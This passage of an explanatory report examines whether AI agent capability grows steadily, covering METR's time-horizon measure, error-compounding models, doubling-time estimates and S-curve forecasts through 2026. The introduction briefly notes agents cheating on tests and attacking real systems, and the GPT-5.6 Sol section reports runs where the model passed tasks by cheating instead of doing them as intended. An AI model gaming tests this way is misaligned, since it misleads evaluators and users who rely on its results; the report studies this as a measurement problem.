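# Does AI agent capability compound steadily? Evidence from multi-day runs and counterexamples

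## What steady compounding would mean and how agents are measured

An AI agent is an AI model that works towards a goal over many steps, using tools such as a terminal or a web browser. To fix a bug, an agent might read the code, edit a file, run the tests, look at what failed and try again. The software that runs this loop is called the harness, or scaffold. It also carries out the tool calls, keeps notes that the model can reread, recovers from crashes and, when there are several agents, divides the work among them. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, reports that the harness often limits an agent more than the model does. A better result may therefore come from a better model, a better harness or both.

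During 2026, agents began to run for days at a time. Some runs produced large programs and mathematical proofs, while other agents failed at ordinary professional work, cheated on tests or attacked real computer systems. Both kinds of result are relevant to the common forecasting assumption that agent capability compounds steadily, meaning that it grows by a roughly constant factor each year.

Checking the assumption requires a unit of capability. In March 2025, the research organisation METR introduced the time horizon, which is the length of task an agent can complete at a stated success rate, measured by the time a skilled human needs. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do a set of tasks and averages the times of their successful attempts, though it uses expert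 estimates for some tasks. It then runs an agent several times on each task and fits a curve of the agent's success rate against human time. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve gives a 50% success rate. The doubling time is how long it takes for the best models' horizon to double.

### Smooth, exponential and self-feeding progress

People who speak of steady progress may mean any of three things, and evidence against one of them can leave the others standing.

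Progress is smooth if each new model lands near where the earlier ones pointed, with no large jumps or stalls. A smooth curve can be a straight line or can level off. In *Straight lines on graphs*, METR's Joel Becker argues for regularity, starting from the assumption that AI capabilities stand at very different levels in different domains but improve at similar rates, which he offers as an intuition rather than a literal claim. A jump or stall counts against smoothness only if it is larger than the measurement error. In a January note on the limits of its measure, METR (2026) put its usual error bars at a factor of about two in each direction, and wider for the strongest models. Becker adds that the trend rests on about 20 effective data points, too few to tell a real break from noise. One surprising model is therefore weak evidence against smoothness, though several in a row on the same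 side of the trend line would be much stronger evidence.

Progress is exponential if the doubling time stays constant, so that going from one-hour tasks to two-hour tasks takes as long as going from 100-hour tasks to 200-hour tasks. The usual evidence for this is METR's series, which has a long-run doubling time of six to seven months. A doubling time that drifted in either direction would be evidence against steady exponential growth. If each doubling takes longer than the last, growth is slowing even while new models keep setting records. Exponential growth can also come in uneven jumps that average out to the same factor every year. The long-run doubling time would then be constant, but forecasts made six months ahead would still be wrong.

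Progress feeds on itself if AI systems speed up the research that produces better AI systems, which shortens the doubling time. A shorter doubling time alone cannot establish this feedback loop, because more spending on computing or a new training method would also shorten it. Measuring capability by time horizon might have the same effect. METR sees a good argument that an AI with fully general ability would have an infinite time horizon. If so, the measured horizon must at some point grow faster than exponentially, whatever drives it. Support for a feedback loop therefore has to include direct measurements of how much AI speeds up research. A doubling time that held steady while AI took over more of the research would count against a strong loop, although a simultaneous slowdown in computing growth could hide one.

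### Human task time, run length and agent-hours

A five-hour time horizon and a ten-day run are measurements of different things, and headlines often treat them as one.

A time horizon measures task difficulty by how long the task takes a human. METR states that it is not how long an agent can act alone. Agents typically finish the tasks they can complete several times faster than people do, partly because they often write code in one go and look fewer things up. The human times are also longer than one might assume, because they represent a capable newcomer to the project, such as a freelance contractor, rather than an engineer who has maintained the code for years.

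Run length is the clock time for which an agent or a group of agents works. Nijkamp, Pakhomov and colleagues (2026), in *An Architecture for Long-Horizon Agents*, give a well-documented example from Salesforce. Their system successfully reproduced a published reinforcement learning result in ten days, with a human attending once a day. A clock woke a supervising session 211 times, and each time the session read its files, decided what to do next and saved its state. The system also used 403 sessions of a cheaper worker and 35 of a stronger one, and referred 25 questions to the human. This run does not establish a ten-day time horizon, because METR's scale is based on how long the job would take a skilled human, which might be one week or two months. A single success also gives no success rate, and Nijkamp and colleagues call the campaign an existence proof, not a benchmark.

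Agent-hours are run length multiplied by the number of agents. If 10,000 agents work for 88 hours, the length of one mathematical run in 2026, the total is 880,000 agent-hours, or about 440 working years at 2,000 hours a year. This total measures effort and need not imply a task that long, because METR counts 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. METR's example of a long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier attempts. The more the pieces of a large run rely on one another, the more it resembles the debugging example, but the agent-hour total does not measure this reliance.

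### How errors add up

Long tasks are hard partly because each added step is another chance to fail. Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability *p*, independently of the others, and any error ruins the task. It then completes *n* steps with probability *pⁿ*, and the task length at which it succeeds half the time is ln 0.5 / ln *p* steps.

| Success per step | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success |
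|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 | 22 |
| 99.5% | 138 | 45 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 |

Halving an agent's error rate per step doubles the length of the tasks it can finish. A move from 99% to 99.5% accuracy looks small on a test that scores single steps, yet the agent can now finish tasks twice as long. By this arithmetic, the doubling time stays constant as long as the error rate per step keeps halving at regular intervals. Increasing task length tenfold, from 69 steps to 693, takes less than one percentage point of extra accuracy per step, so a large jump in what agents can finish doesn't necessarily mean a large jump in the underlying skill. An unfamiliar tool that lowers accuracy by the same amount would cut task length from 693 steps back to 69.

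Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, used this formula to argue that short tests understate progress, and then tested its assumptions. They gave language models a dictionary that assigned whole numbers to common five-letter words. At each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task needed no planning or outside knowledge. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first step, but the accuracy of the best model in that experiment, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% within 15 turns. At a steady 99% per step, it would not have fallen below 50% until turn 69.

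To find out why accuracy per step fell as a task went on, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the record of earlier turns to contain a chosen share of wrong answers. The more errors a model's history contained, the more new ones it made, an effect they call self-conditioning. Larger models handled long histories better but were just as susceptible to this effect. Models trained to reason at length before answering did not show it, even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong.

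A further test measured the most steps a model could carry out in one turn with at least 80% accuracy. OpenAI's GPT-5 managed 2,176 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120. Under the constant-error formula, that eighteenfold gap corresponds to per-step accuracies of about 99.99% and 99.81%.

Newer models have since replaced the ones in this study, and adding up numbers is very different from running a software project. Sinha and colleagues describe success on their task as necessary but not sufficient for long real-world tasks. Their scoring also gives no credit for self-correction, though it can matter a great deal. If an agent is right on 99% of steps and catches nine in ten of its mistakes, its effective error rate is 0.1%, and its 50% length rises from 69 steps to 693. Test suites and other automatic checks in a harness can help catch those mistakes. Step-by-step experiments continued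 into 2026, but much of the later debate shifted to METR's data and a simpler model of failure.

### The half-life model and its trouble with Claude Opus 4.5

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2025) applied the idea of constant error to minutes instead of steps. He proposed that an agent has a constant hazard for every minute a human would need for the task. A hazard, in survival analysis, is the chance of failing in the next moment given survival so far. If the hazard is constant, success decays exponentially with task length, as a radioactive substance decays with time, and the 50% horizon is the agent's half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

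The constant-hazard model makes precise predictions. The 80% horizon should be ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or 0.32, of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth of it. When Ord wrote, the best model on METR's list was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. He judged that ratio, 0.25, close enough given the noise. Other models fitted less well. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025), the METR paper that supplied his data, found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, while a constant hazard implies about three times.

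Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model that METR added to its list in December 2025, also fits the half-life model poorly. Its 50% horizon on METR's original task suite was 4 hours 49 minutes (289 minutes), from which the half-life model predicts an 80% horizon of about 93 minutes. The measured 80% horizon was 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. METR's 95% interval for the 50% horizon was very wide, from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, but even the lower end would imply an 80% horizon of 35 minutes. Some of the gap may arise because METR reads both horizons off one two-parameter curve, so unexpected successes on very long tasks can flatten the curve and lower the 80% figure.

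Uneven difficulty is another possible explanation, since human time is only a rough guide to how hard a task is for an AI. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 30 minutes on half of all tasks and 50 hours on the other half. The hazard is constant within every task, but across the mixture the 50% horizon is about 147 minutes and the 80% horizon about 22, a ratio of 0.15. The hard tasks bring success below 80% early on, and the easy ones keep it near 50% for a long time. Results for GPT-5 look like such a mixture. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, around its 50% horizon, METR found that it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest. If all tasks of a given length were equally hard, and METR ran each one six times, fewer than one in ten would have the same result every time.

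Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote in 2025. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), he withdrew the assumption of a constant hazard. He accepted a reanalysis that fitted a more flexible curve to METR's data and found a falling hazard for every model, so the further an agent got, the less likely it was to fail in the next minute. If so, long runs would be less likely to fail than the half-life model implies.

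*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) showed that the curves cannot support that conclusion. When the 80% horizon is less than a quarter of the 50% horizon, a METR-style curve is compatible with hazards that fall, stay constant or rise within each task, as long as tasks differ enough from one another. Claude Opus 4.5 meets this condition, since its 80% horizon is 27 minutes and its 50% horizon is 289 minutes, a ratio of about 9%.

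Repeated runs of the same task can distinguish a falling hazard from uneven task difficulty. If the hazard is constant, two runs should both succeed on tasks of a given length exactly as often as a single run succeeds on tasks twice as long, whatever the mixture of easy and hard tasks. If the hazard falls, the matching single-run tasks should be more than twice as long. Zhao found no model in METR's public data for which they reliably were. For the five strongest models in the older data release, they were reliably less than twice as long, which suggests either that failure grows more likely as a task proceeds or that difficulty rises faster than human time. This last result is fragile, because it disappears in the newer release when only tasks with measured human times are included. All of the results also assume that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length. Uneven difficulty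 is still the better-supported explanation, since the repeated runs show it directly and show no sign of a falling hazard.

The dispute matters most for work that has to be right nearly every time. Ord notes that two curves that fit METR's data about equally well imply 99% horizons that differ by a factor of 20. METR estimates that measuring that horizon properly would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task length, with almost no faulty ones, but its current suite has only 228 tasks in total.

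## METR's time-horizon series, 2019 to 2026

METR's time-horizon series starts with GPT-2 in 2019, and forecasters cite it more than any other evidence for steady compounding. Each point condenses one model's results on a suite of tasks into a single length of time. Whether the points show steady growth depends partly on the models and partly on how METR calculates that length from the results.

### From timed tasks to a horizon

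The task suite METR used from January 2026 combines RE-Bench, a set of machine learning research problems; HCAST, which covers software, machine learning and cybersecurity; and some shorter software tasks. All the tasks are self-contained, and a program can score them.

METR times people doing the tasks, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agents, and asks them to work as quickly as they can. It then takes the geometric mean of their successful times, which gives one slow worker less influence than an ordinary average would. If three people finish in one, two and eight hours, the geometric mean is about 2.5 hours, while the ordinary average is 3.7. Leaving out failed attempts probably makes the hardest tasks look shorter than they are, because the people who failed would have needed more time.

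According to METR, staff first run the model on a small development set to choose a harness and fix failures unrelated to the model's ability. They then run it six independent times on every task in a separate test set, with limits on time and the amount of text it may process in each run. Software and staff flag runs that may have passed by cheating, and several reviewers check them and settle the final scores. An evaluation usually takes at least one to two weeks.

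The last step is to fit a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that stays between 0 and 1, to success against the logarithm of task length. In terms of the human time *t*, the curve is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^*β*)

where *h* is the 50% horizon and *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is *h* / 4^(1/*β*), so it is a quarter of the 50% horizon if *β* is 1 and less than a quarter if the curve is flatter. Each doubling of task length divides the odds of success by 2^*β*.

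Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, shows how flat these curves can be. METR first estimated its 50% horizon at 14 hours 30 minutes and its 80% horizon at 1 hour 3 minutes, which implies a *β* of about 0.53. On that curve, the model would fail about one in twelve tasks that take a person nine minutes, but would complete more than a third of tasks that take 40 hours.

A flat curve also makes the horizon hard to estimate precisely. Suppose a model's true success rate at some task length is 50%, but by luck its measured rate is 62%. The estimated horizon would be about 1.6 times the true one if *β* were 1, and about 2.5 times if *β* were 0.53.

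### The record from GPT-2 to Claude Mythos Preview

GPT-2 had a 50% time horizon of two seconds, and GPT-3, released in May 2020, had one of nine seconds. Those two values and GPT-3.5's still come from METR's original task suite. The later values in the table come from several versions of the measurement, because METR has revised its tasks and calculations.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | Edition |
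|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | March 2022 | 36 seconds | Original suite |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | January 2026 suite |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | January 2026 suite |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes | January 2026 suite |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes | January 2026 suite |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 11 hours 59 minutes | After the March 2026 correction |
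| Claude Mythos Preview | Early 2026 | At least 16 hours | After the March 2026 correction |

From GPT-2 to Claude Opus 4.6, the time horizon doubled about 14 times in seven years, or once every six months on average. Measurement error could not plausibly explain a rise that large, but comparisons between neighbouring models are much less reliable.

Lee (2026) pointed out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon runs from 5 to 66 hours. The point estimate was twice that of the previous leader, GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released only two months earlier. This strengthened the impression that progress was accelerating, but Lee argued that with an interval that wide, nobody could tell whether the acceleration was real or a statistical artefact. METR's David Rein similarly warned on Twitter that "when we say the measurement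 is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

The interval is also lopsided. The estimate is 2.4 times the lower end, while the upper end is 5.5 times the estimate. Repeated successes show that a model's horizon is at least a certain length, but only failures on harder tasks can set an upper limit, and Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks METR had.

For Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that METR added in May, the 50% figure is only a lower bound. The 80% horizon is more informative because METR has many more tasks of that length. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, an essay that criticizes how forecasters use the series, puts the model's 80% horizon at four hours. Claude Opus 4.6's was about one hour in February, so the horizon nearly doubled twice within a few months. That is a large step for a supposedly smooth series, though both figures have wide error bars.

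### Doubling times for three windows

The estimated doubling time depends on which models are included in the fit. Kwa and colleagues put it at about seven months for models released between 2019 and early 2025. METR's January 2026 refit gave three shorter doubling times, which imply considerably different yearly growth factors.

| Models included | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
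| 2019 to early 2025, original paper | About 7 months | 3.3 times |
| Since 2019, January 2026 refit | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| Since 2023, January 2026 refit | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| Since 2024, January 2026 refit | 89 days | 17 times |

The later the window starts, the faster the growth. If the horizon had grown by the same factor every year since 2019, all of these windows would give about the same answer. This suggests that growth sped up at some point after 2023, but the windows overlap and the later ones contain fewer models, so a few unusually high recent measurements can greatly lower the 89-day figure.

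Forecasts depend heavily on which doubling time is used. Starting from a time horizon of 12 hours in February 2026, it would take 3.8 doublings to reach a model that can complete month-long tasks (167 working hours) half the time. That model would arrive in January 2027 if the horizon doubles every 89 days, in June 2027 if it doubles every 131 days, and in spring 2028 if it doubles every seven months.

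The tasks in the suite affect the doubling time too. In January, METR (2026) replaced its 170-task suite with the 228-task one, a revision called Time Horizon 1.1, and remeasured many of the same models. The estimate for the November 2023 version of GPT-4 fell from nine minutes to four, while GPT-5 rose from 137 minutes to 214 and Claude Opus 4.5 from 289 to 320. Because weaker models scored lower and stronger ones higher, the trend line became steeper, and the doubling time since 2024 dropped from 109 days to 89. METR attributes the changes mainly to the new tasks and random variation between runs, and only a small share to its new testing software. The 20-day difference is a rough guide to how far the measured trend can move when the tasks change but the models don't.

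The recent pace was hard to forecast as it happened. In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, revisited arguments that much larger training runs might have raised the 50% horizon to eight hours by then. GPT-5 had just scored 2 hours 17 minutes on the original suite. He calculated a doubling time of about 135 days for 2025 so far, compared with 185 days for 2024 and 210 historically, and concluded that progress was somewhat faster than before but had involved no very large jumps. Six months later, Claude Opus 4.6 was past eight hours by METR's central estimate. A forecast of eight hours by August 2025 was therefore too high by roughly two doublings, but it was closer to the 2026 values than the seven-month trend, which would have taken GPT-5's original figure to only about four hours by February.

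### The March 2026 correction

On 3 March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting. The correction involved no new runs, but it lowered the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 from about 14.5 hours to 11 hours 59 minutes and those of other recent models by up to 20%.

The mistake concerned regularisation, which penalises large coefficients so that a curve does not follow random variation too closely. Penalising *β* flattens the curve. The flatter curve still has to match the model's average success rate, so it pivots around the middle of the data, and its 50% point moves away from that middle. The point moves towards even longer tasks for a strong model that succeeds on well over half of the tasks, and towards even shorter ones for a weak model that fails most of them. Too much regularisation therefore exaggerates the horizons of strong models and understates those of weak ones, which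 makes growth look faster than it was.

The correction had little effect on the trend. A 17% cut is about a quarter of a doubling, or one month of progress at a doubling time of four months. The 89-day and 131-day figures date from before the correction, but even if the newest models all lost the full 20%, the doubling time since 2024 would lengthen by only about four days. The change to Claude Opus 4.6 is also minor compared with its interval of 5 to 66 hours. However, the correction shows that the 50% horizon of a top model had come to depend on the assumed shape of the curve as well as on the runs.

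### New models that set no record

Some prominent releases scored below earlier models. The June 2025 preview of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had a 50% horizon of 39 minutes, less than half the 92 minutes of OpenAI's earlier o3. In February 2026, METR added OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.3-Codex 16 days after adding GPT-5.2, but GPT-5.2 had the higher estimate. In April, Lee still named GPT-5.2 as the previous leader.

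Neither result is strong evidence against steady growth at the frontier. Gemini 2.5 Pro came from a different company, and one company can lag on agent tasks while others advance. The two OpenAI models came out within about two months of each other. Even an 89-day doubling time predicts a gain of only about 60% over that period, which could easily fall within METR's error bars. But these releases are evidence against the idea that every new model improves on the last. A business that planned around its supplier's next model might have gained nothing on this measure.

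The trend describes the best models, and METR left some models out of its January remeasurement because they were far behind the frontier at release and unlikely to affect the line. Tracking only the best models is reasonable for a chart of the frontier, but it introduces a bias, because when several models are about equally capable, the one with the luckiest measurement sets the record. With three equal models and independent errors of a factor of two in each direction, the highest measurement would average about 35% above the true value. The real bias should be smaller, because the models attempt the same tasks and so share many errors. A constant bias would raise the whole line without making it steeper. Growth would look too fast only if the number of competing models rose, as it probably did between 2023 and 2026.

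The series also has gaps. In August 2026 it had no estimates for Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 or xAI's Grok 4.3. METR warns readers not to treat the list as a complete record of the most capable models, because it has limited staff and publishes only estimates it is confident in. The missing estimates might have shown a stall or a jump in time horizons.

### Too few long tasks

The January revision raised the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. On the old suite, the upper end of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 had been more than four times the estimate. The increase narrowed that interval but was not enough for the models that followed. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to the chart in May, it also added a notice that the suite's measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

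METR (2026) anticipated this problem in its progress report for February, which noted that the tasks behind the original horizons had mostly taken people eight hours or less and that rapid progress would require new ones. Adding long tasks takes a lot of work, however. Timing two people on each of 50 32-hour tasks takes 3,200 hours of specialist work, even if nobody fails. Models may outgrow the new tasks by the time that work is done. If the time horizon doubles every four months, a suite with tasks four times as long covers only eight more months of progress.

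If progress had stalled just above 16 hours in the spring of 2026, this ceiling would have kept the chart from showing it for months. The chart would also have missed a sudden jump to 60 hours. The lack of a visible break in METR's 50% series between May and November was therefore no evidence that growth had stayed on trend.

### GPT-5.6 Sol and the scoring of cheating

In June 2026, METR published three estimates of the 50% time horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, because the result depended on how METR scored runs in which the model had cheated, meaning that it got a passing score without doing the task as intended. The estimate was 11.3 hours if those runs counted as failures, 71 hours under an intermediate treatment, and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. METR did not consider the figures robust.

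None of these choices is clearly right. Counting a run with cheating as a failure understates the model's ability if it could have solved the task honestly, and counting it as a success overstates that ability if it could not. Excluding the run makes sense only if the model would have done about as well on that task as on similar ones, which is doubtful if it cheats mostly when it is stuck. To find out, METR would need the model to attempt the same tasks again without cheating, and a developer cannot simply switch that behaviour off.

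The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, a gap of 4.6 doublings, or a year and a half of progress at four months per doubling. The same runs could therefore have been cited as evidence against steady growth in either direction. At 11.3 hours, the model would have shown no advance on Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, and a sceptic could have pointed to a stall. At 71 hours, it would have been far ahead of the trend. The lowest figure is the most relevant to someone who wants to delegate a long job, because a faked result is of no use to them, but it may be too reassuring to someone worried about what a determined system could do.

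### The November 2026 update

METR released a new edition of the measurement on 20 November 2026. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report results for public models on work relevant to AI research and development, and they add in the full title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The new suite contains tasks estimated to take humans far longer than those in the old one, and more open-ended work, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

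The best models now complete tasks that take a person about a working week. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives this figure for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and other recent models, along with a doubling time of roughly 3.6 months, or about tenfold growth per year. Both the task length and the doubling time come from reporting by The Information. These numbers are second-hand and rounded, but they replace the lower bound of 16 hours as the best estimate of where the frontier stood in late 2026.

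They can also be used to check the earlier trends. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes in the January edition, and GPT-6 Astra came out in September, a little over nine months after Claude Opus 4.5. The table extrapolates from the January value using each doubling time then available.

| Doubling time used | Horizon forecast for September 2026 |
|---|---|
| 7 months | 13 hours |
| 131 days | 24 hours |
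| 89 days | 48 hours |

A working week, read as a 50% horizon, is about 40 hours. The seven-month trend, based on the full record since 2019, is too low by a factor of three, more than METR's usual error of about a factor of two in either direction. The other two forecasts fall within that error. Starting from a lower value for Claude Opus 4.5, to allow for the March correction, would reduce each forecast by up to a fifth and bring the 89-day one almost exactly to 40 hours. The comparison is rough because it spans two task suites, and the January change of suite alone shifted GPT-5's horizon by more than half. Still, exponential growth continued through 2026 at the faster pace of recent years.

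The update gives no sign that growth was still accelerating. If doubling times had kept shrinking after January, the later estimate should have been below 89 days, but it was 3.6 months, or about 110 days. The difference is too small to show a slowdown, particularly since the January change of suite alone had shifted the figure by 20 days. The result is consistent with a roughly constant growth rate after an earlier acceleration.

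Longer tasks restore some of the headroom that the old suite had lost, but they make human completion times less certain. A working week is a long time to pay several specialists to attempt the same problem, so more of the task lengths are likely to be expert estimates. Errors in individual estimates partly cancel out, but if experts consistently overestimate the length of long tasks by a factor of two, the horizons of the strongest models will come out up to twice as long as they should, and the trend will look steeper.

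Time horizons also depend on the kind of work. METR expects them to range over several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. In earlier work, it found that agents did worse when tasks were messier or when people judged the whole result instead of a program checking it. The November edition shows a similar split, with models still falling short of people on the judgement tasks METR had added. OpenAI estimates in *Research acceleration* (2026) that agents completed 46% of its two-to-four-hour research tasks in October, so a horizon of a working week on METR's suite corresponds to one of a few hours on OpenAI's everyday research.

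## Which curve fits the record

Forecasters have fitted four kinds of curve to the time-horizon record. All four rise steeply over the years METR has measured, but they imply very different horizons for 2028. In the table, *h* is the time horizon, *t* is time, and the other letters are constants that forecasters estimate from the data.

| Candidate | Formula | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| One exponential | *h* = *a*·e^(*kt*) | Constant since 2019 |
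| Exponential that steepened | The same, with a larger *k* from 2024 | Drops once, then stays constant |
| Faster than exponential | For example, *h* = *a* / (*T* − *t*) | Keeps shrinking |
| S-curve | *h* = *L* / (1 + e^(−*k*(*t* − *t*₀))) | Keeps lengthening until growth stops |

Doubling times have been shorter since 2024, which is evidence against a single exponential. METR's November edition showed no sign of continued acceleration. An S-curve is harder to rule out than either a single exponential or continued acceleration.

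### Why an early S-curve looks exponential

An S-curve, also called a sigmoid or logistic curve, rises towards a ceiling, *L*. The total number of cases in an epidemic often follows one, growing quickly while nearly everyone is still susceptible, then levelling off as fewer people are left to infect.

An S-curve far below its ceiling is almost identical to an exponential with the same starting rate. It falls below that exponential by a percentage equal to the share of the ceiling it has reached. A horizon at 10% of its ceiling is 10% below the exponential, and it falls to half the exponential's value only at half the ceiling. This is also the inflection point, where monthly gains in hours stop growing and start to shrink. METR's usual error for one model is a factor of two, so a single measurement is too imprecise to reliably show a slowdown before the inflection point.

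S-curves with very different ceilings can look alike early on. Suppose two start on the same exponential, but one levels off at 100 hours and the other at 10,000. When the exponential reaches 10 hours, the curves are at 9.1 and 10.0 hours. When it reaches 100 hours, a year later if the doubling time is 110 days, they are at 50 and 99. A long series of models can reveal a slowdown sooner than one model can, but METR's trend rests on only about 20 effective data points.

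Tests with percentage scores cannot settle the question either. The blog post *Large language models are not improving exponentially* criticises the management professor Ethan Mollick for drawing exponential curves through such scores. His curve for GDPval, which compares AI work with that of human experts, doubled every 237 days and stood at 87% on 5 March 2026, so it would have passed 100% around 21 April. The post concludes that S-curves fit these scores better and that, taken at face value, they are evidence of slowing improvement. S-curves do fit better, but scores must flatten near 100% however fast the models are improving. The time horizon has no built-in maximum, so it is better for detecting a plateau.

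### A forecast of levelling off

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026), a paper from the Wharton School, fitted a single S-curve to METR's time horizons for 15 record-setting models, from GPT-2 to OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max of November 2025. The curve's inflection point fell on 6 June 2025, so on this fit, AI progress had already begun to slow eight months before the paper was released.

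The S-curve's mean squared error was 27, against 340 for METR's exponential, which corresponds to typical errors of about 5 and 18 minutes. However, Ge and colleagues had fitted the S-curve to minimise this error, while METR fits the logarithm of the horizon. Squared error in minutes also gives nearly all the weight to recent models. Overestimating GPT-3's nine-second horizon tenfold adds about as much error as missing GPT-5's 137 minutes by 1%. The result therefore depends mostly on models released since late 2024, whose horizons rose in a roughly straight line when plotted in minutes. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is not fair.

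They also proposed a reason for a plateau. Their second model treats the horizon as the product of two technologies, the base model and the reasoning ability that developers have trained into models since OpenAI's o1 in 2024:

*h* = *γ*₁ · *b*(*t*) · (1 + *γ*₂ · *r*(*t*))

Here *b* is the base component and *r* is the reasoning component, which counts only for models trained to reason. Each follows its own S-curve, with fitted inflection points at 21 November 2024 for the base component and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. On this account, base models were levelling off just as reasoning took over, and the two S-curves together looked like one exponential. Ge and colleagues prove more generally that a product of several evenly spaced S-curves grows roughly exponentially until the last component passes its inflection point, then levels off. Further exponential growth would need another breakthrough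 on the scale of reasoning. Their projection stayed close to METR's until about 3 July 2026 and flattened after that.

Results from later models have ruled out the single S-curve. An S-curve's ceiling is twice its height at the inflection point. The fit put that point in June 2025, when the record was between o3's 92 minutes and GPT-5's 137, which implied a ceiling of roughly three to four and a half hours. Claude Opus 4.5, which METR had added in December but was not among the 15 models, had already reached 4 hours 49 minutes on the same task suite. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in the month the paper appeared, and Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours. METR's newer suite gives longer horizons for strong models, but allowing for that raises the ceiling to only about seven hours.

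The two-component model is harder to test because METR's old series ends with models released in April 2026, but a rough check is possible. On METR's seven-month trend, GPT-5's 137 minutes would have grown to nearly seven hours by early July. If reasoning was then halfway to its ceiling and the base component was almost flat, the horizon could at most double again, to about 13 hours, or 21 on the newer suite. The best models of late 2026 reportedly manage a working week, nearly twice those 21 hours, though this figure is too rough to refute the two-component model. The projection was also too low for Claude Opus 4.6 in February, by about a factor of two even after allowing for the change of suite.

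Ge and colleagues said they wanted to show how fragile exponential forecasts are, not to make a rigorous forecast of their own. The blogger Scott Alexander was less forgiving in Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, published in May. He accepts that every exponential eventually ends, but sees no reason for it to end just when someone analyses it. UN demographers repeatedly forecast that falling birth rates would level off, and energy forecasters expected the same of growth in solar power, yet both trends continued. Alexander chose these examples because the forecasts failed, so they do not show how often such forecasts fail. He also describes a real plateau in the airspeed record, which rose through several generations of engine and then stopped at about 3,500 km/h because nobody had enough reason to pay for the next one.

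For a trend whose causes are unknown, Alexander recommends Lindy's law, the rule of thumb that a process will continue for about as long as it has already lasted. Counting from 2019, he puts the chance that the AI trend ends within two years at 22%, or 1 − 7/(7 + 2). This result depends heavily on the starting date. Under his rule, the count starts when the trend last changed shape, so if growth steepened in 2024, the current trend was about two years old when he wrote. The same formula then gives a 50% chance of another change within two years, which could be a slowdown or a further acceleration.

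Alexander also asks anyone who predicts a plateau to explain what will cause it, such as a limit on computing or new algorithms. Ge and colleagues partly do this by attributing recent growth to reasoning in their two-component model. But they inferred the date of reasoning's slowdown from the shape of the curve, without separate evidence that training for reasoning was nearing a limit.

### Evidence that growth sped up in 2024

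A curve with enough adjustable constants can fit almost any past record, so a fairer test is to fit it to early models and see how well it predicts later ones. *The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026) fitted an exponential to the horizons of frontier models released in 2023 and 2024, then compared it with the eight frontier models that followed. All eight had longer horizons than the curve predicted, the median model by a factor of 3.6.

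That is nearly two extra doublings and well outside METR's usual error. The eight misses aren't independent, because an error in a slope estimated from a handful of early models affects the predictions for all the later ones. The 1 in 256 chance of eight independent misses all falling on the high side therefore doesn't apply. Malo and colleagues add that the choice of models and changes in the mix of tasks may have affected the result. Even so, a slowdown in 2025 should have put the later models below the line. The test favours a trend that steepened, though it cannot distinguish one speed-up from continuous acceleration.

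Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) applies the same principle to more than one measure. The research organisation's April report covers four:

- the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score per model
- the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon
- an index that Epoch built from several mathematics tests
- an index based on WeirdML V2, a test of machine learning programming

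Epoch tried eight curves on each measure, from a straight line to a hyperbola that becomes infinite at a finite date. It fitted each curve to the earliest few models, predicted the later ones, then added one more model to the fitting data and repeated. The main score was the average error over the next six months. This penalises a flexible curve that follows random variation in the early data, because it will predict badly.

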